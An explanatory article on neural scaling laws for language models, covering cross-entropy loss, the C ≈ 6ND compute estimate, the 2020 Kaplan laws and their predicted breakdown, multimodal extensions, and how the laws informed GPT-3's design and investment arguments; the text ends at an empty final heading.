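# Neural scaling laws as a tool for forecasting and planning AI development

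## What is a neural scaling law?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the performance of a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers) to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain such a law by training many networks of different sizes, measuring how well each one performs and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known examples concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of these models falls along a smooth curve as they grow. In March 2022 a team at DeepMind corrected the advice OpenAI's researchers had drawn from their curves. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters and policymakers have used them to reason about how AI will develop.

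The word "law" overstates the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes scaling laws as regularities measured within a controlled family of experiments, not universal laws like those of physics.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are typically words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports OpenAI's results, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

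During the first stage of training, called pretraining, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the adjustable numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Later stages turn the result into a useful assistant, and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not cover them.

The measure of success is the loss (in full, cross-entropy loss). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gave the four words the following invented probabilities:

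| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 10.60, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.65. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ the formula is:

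L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Loss is a kind of average surprise, so lower is better. It would be zero for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 10.8 for one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Here the perplexity is about 14, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens.

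Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's own models on a private collection of computer code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. This means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37%, GPT-4 one of 40%, and the recent models more than 45%. Losses are comparable only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, so a loss of 0.9 on code can't be compared with a loss of 2.65 on a sentence about chocolate.

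### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Scaling laws for language models use three quantities. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers. Dataset size, D, is the number of tokens in the training data. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations the training run performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication).

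A simple estimate ties the three together. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the network, and Kaplan and colleagues put its cost at about twice that of the first. That is four more operations, six in all, for each parameter and each token:

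C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Older papers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the same run takes about seven.

The estimate is rough because it leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones and assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. The omitted computation was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. Their N also excludes the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

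Most importantly for planning, a compute budget fixes only the product of N and D. The same 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP could train a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 100 million parameters on a trillion tokens. These models would not perform equally well, and the studies of 2020 and 2022 reached different conclusions about which split is best.

### What a power law means

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, if every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies loss by 0.9, a loss of 4.00 falls to 3.60 after the first increase, then to 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. The formula is L = A × C^−α, where L is loss, C is compute, A sets the height of the curve and the exponent α sets its steepness. In this example α is 0.046, because 10^−0.046 is 0.9. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent close to this for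 compute.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by 10%. The absolute reductions shrink, from 0.40 to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.29, while the additional compute needed grows tenfold each time. If the first model used one unit of compute, the first step takes nine additional units and the fourth takes 9,000. Halving the loss would take nearly four million times the original compute. "Dependable progress" and "severely diminishing returns" are therefore both accurate descriptions of such a curve.

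Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α × log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why papers on scaling plot their results on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal factors. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the line by the same distance. The straight line makes it easy to extend the trend and to spot runs that deviate from it.

The reason loss follows a power law is unsettled. In one candidate explanation, which Zhao presents as a toy model, data contain many patterns of varying importance, and a growing model learns them roughly from most to least important. If the total importance of the unlearned patterns shrinks as a power of the number already learned, and that number grows as a power of the resources, then the remaining error also follows a power law in the resources. The toy model shows how a power law could arise but does not establish that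 language models work this way, so the case for extrapolating a scaling law rests mainly on how well earlier extrapolations have held.

### Irreducible loss

A pure power law heads towards zero, and loss on real text cannot. Many words can sensibly follow "I really like". If people wrote "chocolate" half the time and "tea" the other half, the best possible predictor would give each a probability of 0.5 and would still have a loss of 0.69 on that token. This floor is the irreducible loss, and most modern formulas include it:

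L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

Here L∞ is the floor, and only the loss above it follows the power law. On log-log axes, the curve of raw loss flattens as it approaches L∞. Subtracting the floor makes it a straight line.

Nobody knows where the floor lies for natural text or code. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves without one, noting that performance would have to flatten before loss reached zero. In an earlier study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu observed a floor in toy problems but never reached it in a realistic one. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it still did not know how inherently unpredictable its own evaluation data was. The floor must therefore be estimated from the curve along with the other unknowns, and small runs constrain it poorly. The table below compares two invented curves, one with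 no floor and one with a floor of 1.

| Relative compute | Loss, no floor (α = 0.046) | Loss, floor of 1 (α = 0.062) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 2.27 |

The curves are almost indistinguishable over the three runs that used the least compute, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide the gap. At a million times the compute, they differ by about 0.14. For a rough comparison, that is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code, though on a different scale. Zhao notes more generally that an error in the floor distorts the estimate of the exponent.

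### Predicting an expensive run from cheap ones

Scaling laws are useful in practice because small models are cheap to train. A developer settles on a training method, trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, and records the final loss of each. The developer then finds the values of L∞, A and α that bring the curve closest to those points. Putting the compute budget of the planned large run into the formula gives its expected loss before the developer has spent most of the money. A hundred trial runs, each with one ten-thousandth of the compute of the large run, would add only 1% to the cost.

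OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without any partial results from it, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted a method whose behaviour at small scale would carry over to large scale.

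Such a forecast depends on the large run differing from the smaller ones only in scale. Zhao lists several things that must stay comparable, including the model's architecture, the mixture of data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way the data is divided into tokens, and the evaluation. Small departures matter because the curves are shallow. When Hestness and colleagues switched optimizers on a model that predicts text letter by letter, loss dropped by about 5% while the slope hardly changed. At the exponent they measured, achieving the same drop by adding data would take about 70% more of it.

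Keeping the kind of data constant becomes harder as training runs grow. Two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ in quality and duplication, and a developer who runs short of good text must repeat it or use lower-quality text. Small runs don't have this problem because they use only a small fraction of the available text.

The fit also assumes that the curve has no break between the small runs and the large one. Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions: a flat stretch where there are too few data to learn from, the power-law region, and a final flattening near the floor. Their image classifiers did no better than random guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, so extrapolating from those runs would have suggested that more data do not help. A bend can also result from a fault in the training. Some of their language models did worse on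 the larger datasets than the power law predicted, and adjusting the training settings closed much of the gap.

Small runs cannot rule out a break in the curve beyond their range. Zhao recommends leaving some of the larger runs out of the fit, checking whether the curve predicts them, and looking for a pattern in the errors. Errors that are all in the same direction suggest that the formula is wrong. This is sensible, but it tests the curve only at sizes the developer can already train.

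### Before 2020

The idea that error falls as a power of the amount of data is decades old. Theorists had derived such curves under simplifying assumptions, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues contributed measurements of these curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They divided each training set into subsets, each twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each subset, and plotted error against the amount of data.

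Power laws appeared in all four fields, but with shallower slopes than expected from theory. Measured by cross-entropy loss, the exponent was about 0.066 for models that predict words and 0.35 for image classifiers. If those slopes held, halving the loss would take about 36,000 times the data for words and seven times for images. Better architectures lowered the curves without making them steeper. Hestness and colleagues already proposed using the curves to project how much computation a given accuracy would require.

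Their method still involved a search for the right model at every size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fixed in advance a rule for enlarging the model and described error as a joint function of data and model size. Leaving aside a correction for very small models, and writing their formula in the notation used here, it is:

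error ≈ A × N^−α + B × D^−β + a constant floor

One term shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grow, so enlarging only the model or only the data eventually stops helping. To test the formula as a forecasting tool, the researchers fitted it to models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using at most one-sixteenth of the full parameter count and one-eighth of the data. They then predicted the results of larger configurations with an average deviation of 4.5%. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, the deviation was 0.5%. They also worked out how to balance model size against data to use the least computation, a problem on which the 2020 and 2022 studies later disagreed. But their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, and they held training settings such as the learning rate constant, so the result was weak evidence about models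 thousands of times larger.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's Law for computer chips, doubling every two years, they would have grown only sevenfold. Where possible, OpenAI counted operations directly, using the same two-times-three reasoning that yields the six in C ≈ 6ND. Elsewhere it worked from the number of processors and the days they ran. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend of that size. The analysis did not include a curve of error against compute, and said of the benefits only that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

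## What did the 2020 study find and advise?

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far larger than those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and used the resulting curves to work out how developers should allocate training compute. They advised putting most of any additional compute into a larger model, adding comparatively little text, and stopping training well before the model had finished improving.

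### The experiments

The models were mainly Transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which combines information from the tokens read so far and passes the result to the next layer. The smallest model had 768 parameters, and the largest had about two million times as many. The training text, WebText2, consisted of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing and trained on amounts from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

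Most runs lasted 250,000 training steps. In each step, the model processed a batch of about half a million tokens, and the optimizer then adjusted the parameters once. Each of these runs therefore processed about 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through the dataset.

A network with a fixed number of parameters, N, can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones, and the study found that this choice mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Forecasters can therefore use N alone to represent most of the design. But a 3% difference isn't negligible, because loss falls slowly as models grow. By the law for parameters given below, achieving the same improvement through size alone would take about 50% more parameters.

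The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The models had a somewhat higher loss on books, Wikipedia and other web pages than on WebText2, but as the models grew, the loss fell at about the same rate on all of these texts.

### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for each of parameters, data and compute. Each law applies only when the other two quantities are not holding the model back:

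L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

For the first law, the researchers trained models of many sizes on the full dataset to convergence, the point where further training barely helps. For the second, they trained a model with about 700 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, ending each run when the test loss stopped falling. For the third, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size reached with a given amount of compute, after correcting for inefficient batch sizes. The large constants in these laws depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens, so the exponents are more informative.

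| What increases | Fall in loss from doubling | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, optimally spent | 3% | 11% | about 1 million times |

Under the first law, a model with a million parameters converges to a loss of about 4.0 nats and one with 1.5 billion parameters to about 2.3, so the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 2% to 10%. The compute law is the shallowest of the three because a developer has to split extra compute between a larger model and more training.

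Small errors in these exponents greatly change the predictions. The compute exponent was 0.057 before the correction for batch size, and with that value, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million times. The evidence covers six orders of magnitude for the parameter law and eight for the compute law, but only a little over two for the data law.

The researchers also fitted a joint formula for parameters and data, in order to measure overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training text that do not help with new text, and large models trained on small datasets are especially prone to it. The formula is:

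L(N, D) = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

Here αN and αD are the exponents for parameters and data, and Nc and Dc are fitted constants. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by about 0.02. To keep the penalty from overfitting below that level, a model trained to convergence needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, roughly all of WebText2. The formula fitted poorly for the smallest dataset, on which a full pass took only 40 training steps.

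### How to divide a compute budget

The overfitting formula gives the amount of text that a model needs if the developer trains it to convergence. A developer with a fixed compute budget has a different problem, because training to convergence may be a poor use of the money. To solve it, Kaplan and colleagues needed a formula for the loss of a model whose training is unfinished. They obtained one by fitting the learning curves, which track loss over the course of a run:

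L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, counted as if the batches were very large. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. The second term shrinks much faster, from 1 nat after 2,100 steps to 0.17 after 21,000 and 0.03 after 210,000.

For a model with a billion parameters trained for 21,000 steps, the formula gives a loss of 2.35 + 0.17, or 2.52. Leaving batch size aside, a developer with ten times as much compute could train the same model for ten times as many steps, which would lower the loss to 2.38, or train a model ten times larger for the original number of steps, which would lower it to 2.14. Once the second term, which depends on the number of steps, is small, using extra compute for a larger model reduces the loss more.

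Batch size complicates the calculation. Each token in a batch gives a slightly different adjustment to the parameters, and the optimizer uses the average. A larger batch makes the average more reliable, so the model needs fewer steps, but beyond a certain size additional tokens are mostly wasted. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) called this the critical batch size in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. It ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million across the tasks they considered, and they could predict it to within an order of magnitude by measuring the noise in the adjustments. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data, which is a reasonable compromise between time and compute. In the 2020 study's language models, the critical batch size did not depend directly on model size, but doubled with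 every 13% fall in loss.

The remaining step is to minimise the loss for a fixed amount of compute. The number of tokens processed is the batch size B times the number of steps S, so the compute formula becomes C = 6 × N × B × S. With C fixed, increasing the model size N reduces the number of steps, so the first term of the learning-curve formula falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the first. An efficient run therefore stops when the loss is still about 10% above the model's converged loss.

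This proportion is the same for every budget, so both terms shrink in line with the total loss. It follows that N grows as L^−13, B as L^−4.8 and S as L^−1.3, where the exponents are the reciprocals of 0.077, 0.21 and 0.76 (0.21 is the fitted exponent for the critical batch size). Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows as L^−19.1. Dividing 13 by 19.1 gives an exponent of 0.68 for model size as a function of compute. Kaplan and colleagues quote 0.71 for this calculation. They also read the best model size at each level of compute directly from their runs, which gave the rule they recommended:

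N ∝ C^0.73, B ∝ C^0.24, S ∝ C^0.03

Multiplying batch size by steps gives D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. With a billion times the compute, the model should be nearly four million times larger and the data only about 270 times larger. Almost all of the additional data goes into larger batches, which many processors can share. The number of steps, which have to run one after another, would less than double. Under this rule, much larger training runs need not take much longer if the developer can buy enough processors and keep them working together.

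Kaplan and colleagues advised training larger models and stopping earlier than was usual. They assumed that researchers typically trained until the loss was about 2% above its final level, and calculated that stopping at 10% with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach a given loss, so the exact size was not critical. They noted that a smaller model also takes less compute to run after training.

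The weak point was the learning curves, because the study used the loss partway through a long run as the loss of a shorter run, although a developer planning a short run would choose different settings. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) and that they had not tested this. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* attribute the later correction to a related fault: a learning-rate schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens made shorter training look less effective than it is, which biased the rule towards models that were too large.

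### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their 2020 laws cannot all hold indefinitely. Under their allocation rule, data grow only as C^0.27, so the best achievable loss under the data law falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or roughly C^−0.03. Loss under the compute law falls faster, as C^−0.05, so the compute law must eventually predict a lower loss than the data allow. The table below, calculated from the constants in the paper, shows the two predictions converging and then crossing.

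| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens under the allocation rule | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The two lines are nearly parallel, so a small shift in either one moves the crossing a long way. Doubling the tokens in every row of the table would move it to more than 10⁵ petaflop/s-days.

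The predicted crossing, at 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), was closer than the researchers suggested when they described it as many orders of magnitude away. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for their standard 250,000 steps would use about 14 petaflop/s-days, about one seven-hundredth of that amount. Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than a third of the compute at the predicted crossing and well inside the prediction's tenfold margin of error. Brown, Mann and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law.

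Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. The argument for this was weak, because the crossing shows only that at least one of the fitted trends must fail. That trend could be the allocation rule, in which case the crossing would not be evidence of an irreducible loss.

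Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same contradiction in models of small images and concluded that the data law, the compute law or the rule for model size had to break down at or before the crossing. They suggested that larger models might learn so efficiently from a single pass through the data that they would eventually reach the limit set by the data law. The compute curve would then bend, and the best balance between model size and data might change. Most of the contradiction would disappear if data grew with the square root of compute, because the lowest achievable loss would then fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law predicts. Researchers revised one of the three, the rule for model size, in 2022.

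### What the researchers claimed and left open

Kaplan and colleagues called their equations a predictive framework and compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They expected larger models to keep performing better and to need less data to reach a given loss. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Trends that held across several orders of magnitude supported the expectation that larger models would perform better, but the remark about data depended on the allocation rule, for which the evidence was much less direct.

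The researchers said they had no theory to explain the scaling laws, which made it hard to tell when the laws could be trusted. They found the scaling with model size and compute especially mysterious. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu has since attributed part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a language model represents many more features of text than its layers have dimensions. This part of the loss would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

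Several of the other caveats concern extrapolation. The researchers had little confidence in their formula for the critical batch size at losses far outside the range they had measured, and a different critical batch size would change how much developers could speed up training by adding processors. The researchers may also have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling. C ≈ 6ND omits computation that grows with input length, so the compute law might not hold for models with very long inputs.

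The most important open question was whether lowering a model's loss also makes it better at tasks other than predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues did not test their models on tasks such as translation or answering questions. They wrote that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as an economy can grow steadily without its growth rate showing which technologies are behind it. This is a severe limitation for forecasters, because even if the compute law held perfectly, it would predict a future model's loss but not what the model could do. Brown and colleagues provided early evidence of a connection when they reported that lower loss went with consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks.

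### Images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results were specific to language. In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, addressed this by training Transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They converted all of this data into sequences of tokens. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, became 3,072 tokens, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue.

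Loss followed a power law plus a constant floor in every new domain. The table below gives some of the fits as a function of compute.

| Data | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Growth of the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | no estimate | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
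| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

The compute exponent for language cannot be compared directly with the others, because it describes the whole loss and they describe only the part above the floor. On the smallest images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. The power law still held there, which is good evidence for the formula. Language was the only domain where Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the floor, even with data from GPT-3.

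Henighan and colleagues had not expected the best model size, shown in the last column, to grow at a similar rate, roughly C^0.7, for such different kinds of data. They concluded that data should grow only as about N^0.4, so that a model ten times larger would need about 2.5 times as many tokens. These results agreed with the 2020 advice but did not support it independently, because they again trained for at least 250,000 steps and read the best model size from points along the learning curves of long runs. A bias in that method could have appeared in every domain. They also cautioned that, at larger scales, the rule implies using fewer tokens than the model has parameters, which none of their efficient runs had yet done.

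The researchers also took models that had learned to generate 32-by-32-pixel images and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Classification error fell as a power law in model size, and it kept falling at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly levelled off. The last small improvements in loss apparently reflected much of what the models had to learn to recognise objects. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence that larger models have stopped becoming more useful.

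The mathematics experiments tested whether larger models are better at problems harder than any seen in training. They were, but only to the extent that they had a lower loss on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally well. A lower loss usually went with more correct answers, but on two types of probability problem, some larger models had a higher loss than smaller ones and still gave more correct answers.

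Henighan and colleagues also tested the GPT-3 family of models on simple questions. For 6 times 4, the smallest models gave more probability to small numbers like those in the question, somewhat larger ones gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. For questions about the first and the second president of the United States, mid-sized models gave more probability to George Washington both times, and only the larger ones distinguished between the two questions. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly with model size throughout.

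## How did the laws help justify GPT-3 and larger models?

In May 2020, four months after the 2020 laws appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. Documents from the time show that the laws influenced GPT-3's design and made its researchers more confident that a giant model would work, but they do not show that OpenAI set out to build very large models because of the laws. People often say that the laws led to GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, ties GPT-3 directly to the rule that a model should grow faster than its data.

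Some of the commitment to larger models came before the scaling laws paper. Microsoft, which provided the cluster of processors on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, first invested in the company in July 2019. That was six months before the paper, so the published laws cannot explain the decision. Developers had also been enlarging their models for years. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Transformer language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years.

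Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a similar order of events. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI began with an almost religious belief that deep learning improves predictably with scale, and that "then we got the scaling results". By his account, the laws were a reason to continue. This is weaker evidence than what OpenAI wrote in 2020, because the quotation has several cuts, appears in an article critical of scaling, and relies on Altman's memory of events long past.

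### How the laws shaped GPT-3

The best evidence that the laws influenced GPT-3 is the list of contributions at the end of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study, with first predicting that a giant language model should show continued gains, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. All ten researchers on the 2020 study also worked on GPT-3, and Dario Amodei, who had guided the study, led the GPT-3 research. Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues later founded the AI company Anthropic, whose *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) also cites the scaling results as part of the justification for training GPT-3. Neither document explains who approved the budget or whether OpenAI would have trained a similar model without the laws.

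The researchers' stated case for GPT-3 relied on more than the scaling laws. Loss had followed a smooth trend with scale and correlated well with performance on many tasks, but their main interest was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Since this ability seemed to depend on absorbing many skills during training, they thought it plausible that it would also improve strongly with scale. They trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis.

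The laws' influence on the design is clearest in how OpenAI divided its compute between model size and training data. The researchers wrote that, based on the 2020 analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. The table compares two of their models with Facebook's RoBERTa-Large and Google's T5-11B.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
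|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 5,600 | 49 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 113 | 55 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 91 | 382 |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |

OpenAI trained a model more than seven times larger than RoBERTa-Large on less than a sixth as many tokens, using roughly the same compute. It does not seem to have made this choice for lack of text. OpenAI had assembled about 500 billion tokens, most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-3's training used less than half of the Common Crawl portion, but went through the smaller collections that OpenAI considered better, such as Wikipedia, two or three times.

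OpenAI followed the direction of the 2020 advice more closely than its formula. For GPT-3's compute budget, the constants published by Kaplan and colleagues give a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on about 180 billion tokens. GPT-3 was about 0.6 times that size, at the edge of the range in which they expected little loss of efficiency. OpenAI also trained all eight GPT-3 models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, the smaller models would have needed far fewer.

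Other results from the same research group helped with more technical choices. The researchers used measurements of the critical batch size to help choose GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens. Because the 2020 study had found that a model's shape matters little, they chose the number and width of the layers to suit the hardware. Each result saves only a modest amount of work, but such results reduce the number of settings a developer has to test at full scale.

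GPT-3's loss then landed close to the trend. OpenAI plotted the eight GPT-3 models together with six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers thought there might be a slight bend in the trend, and even a slight bend would matter. With an exponent of 0.05, a loss 2% above the line matches the law's prediction for a run with a third less compute.

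The result was still good evidence for planning, because GPT-3 differed from the 2020 models in more than scale. OpenAI had replaced the WebText2 dataset with a mixture of five sources, doubled the maximum input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens and simplified the attention calculation in alternate layers. The trend held despite these changes, but because the training and test text were new, nobody could have predicted GPT-3's exact loss from the curves published in January.

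### The investment argument

A developer gets few chances to correct a training run as large as GPT-3's. Because of a programming error, GPT-3's training text included some of the questions OpenAI later used to test it, and OpenAI decided that retraining the model would cost too much. Before committing millions of dollars to one attempt, a developer wants to know how well the model will perform. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws "de-risk" such investments.

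Ganguli and colleagues thought scaling laws would make large training runs easier to justify within big institutions. A developer can estimate the cost of a run from the compute needed to reach a given loss, and can also estimate the return if something of commercial value improves smoothly as loss falls. The run then resembles an engineering project with a known budget and a fairly predictable result, whereas speculative research can require open-ended spending with an uncertain result. The researchers accepted that nobody could predict which search queries a better model would improve, but a search company profits from the average over all its queries, which is easier to predict.

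The laws also help with decisions during development. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, developers know to look for a fault, such as a numerical error that appears only at large scale. If a modification helps small models but its advantage disappears as they grow, researchers can spend their time on something else. Developers can also convert an improvement into an equivalent increase in size. If a new method helps as much as adding 10% more parameters, for example, they can choose whichever is cheaper.

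An experiment in the same paper shows how a trend can be a reason not to spend money. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of different sizes to predict how a person would rate films from 1 to 5, given a description of the person and their earlier ratings. They measured the models' typical error as a root mean square.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
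| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error fell smoothly as the models grew, and the largest model beat the simple method of predicting each film's average rating. But when the researchers extended the trend, they found that a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years, and that even then the cost might not be worth it. Training a model specifically for the task might have given a more encouraging trend.

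The estimated cost is much better supported than the estimated return. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that loss correlates only loosely with performance on many tasks and that particular abilities can appear abruptly. For most products, nobody had a curve like the one for film ratings. In 2022, the laws could reduce the risk that a huge run would fail to lower the loss, but they were much weaker evidence that customers would pay for the result.

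Researchers at Anthropic, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, wrote the paper, so they knew how developers used the laws and had a stake in large models. This also affects the paper's weight as evidence. The paper explains why a rational developer might invest, but it does not document a case where a company or investor approved a training run because of a scaling law.

Altman's more recent statements show how strongly he believes in scaling but add little about what happened in 2020. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he told a Stanford University audience that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". He said the data clearly supported continued scaling and pointed to a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had disproved. He also heads a company that depends on further investment in large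 models.

### The models that followed

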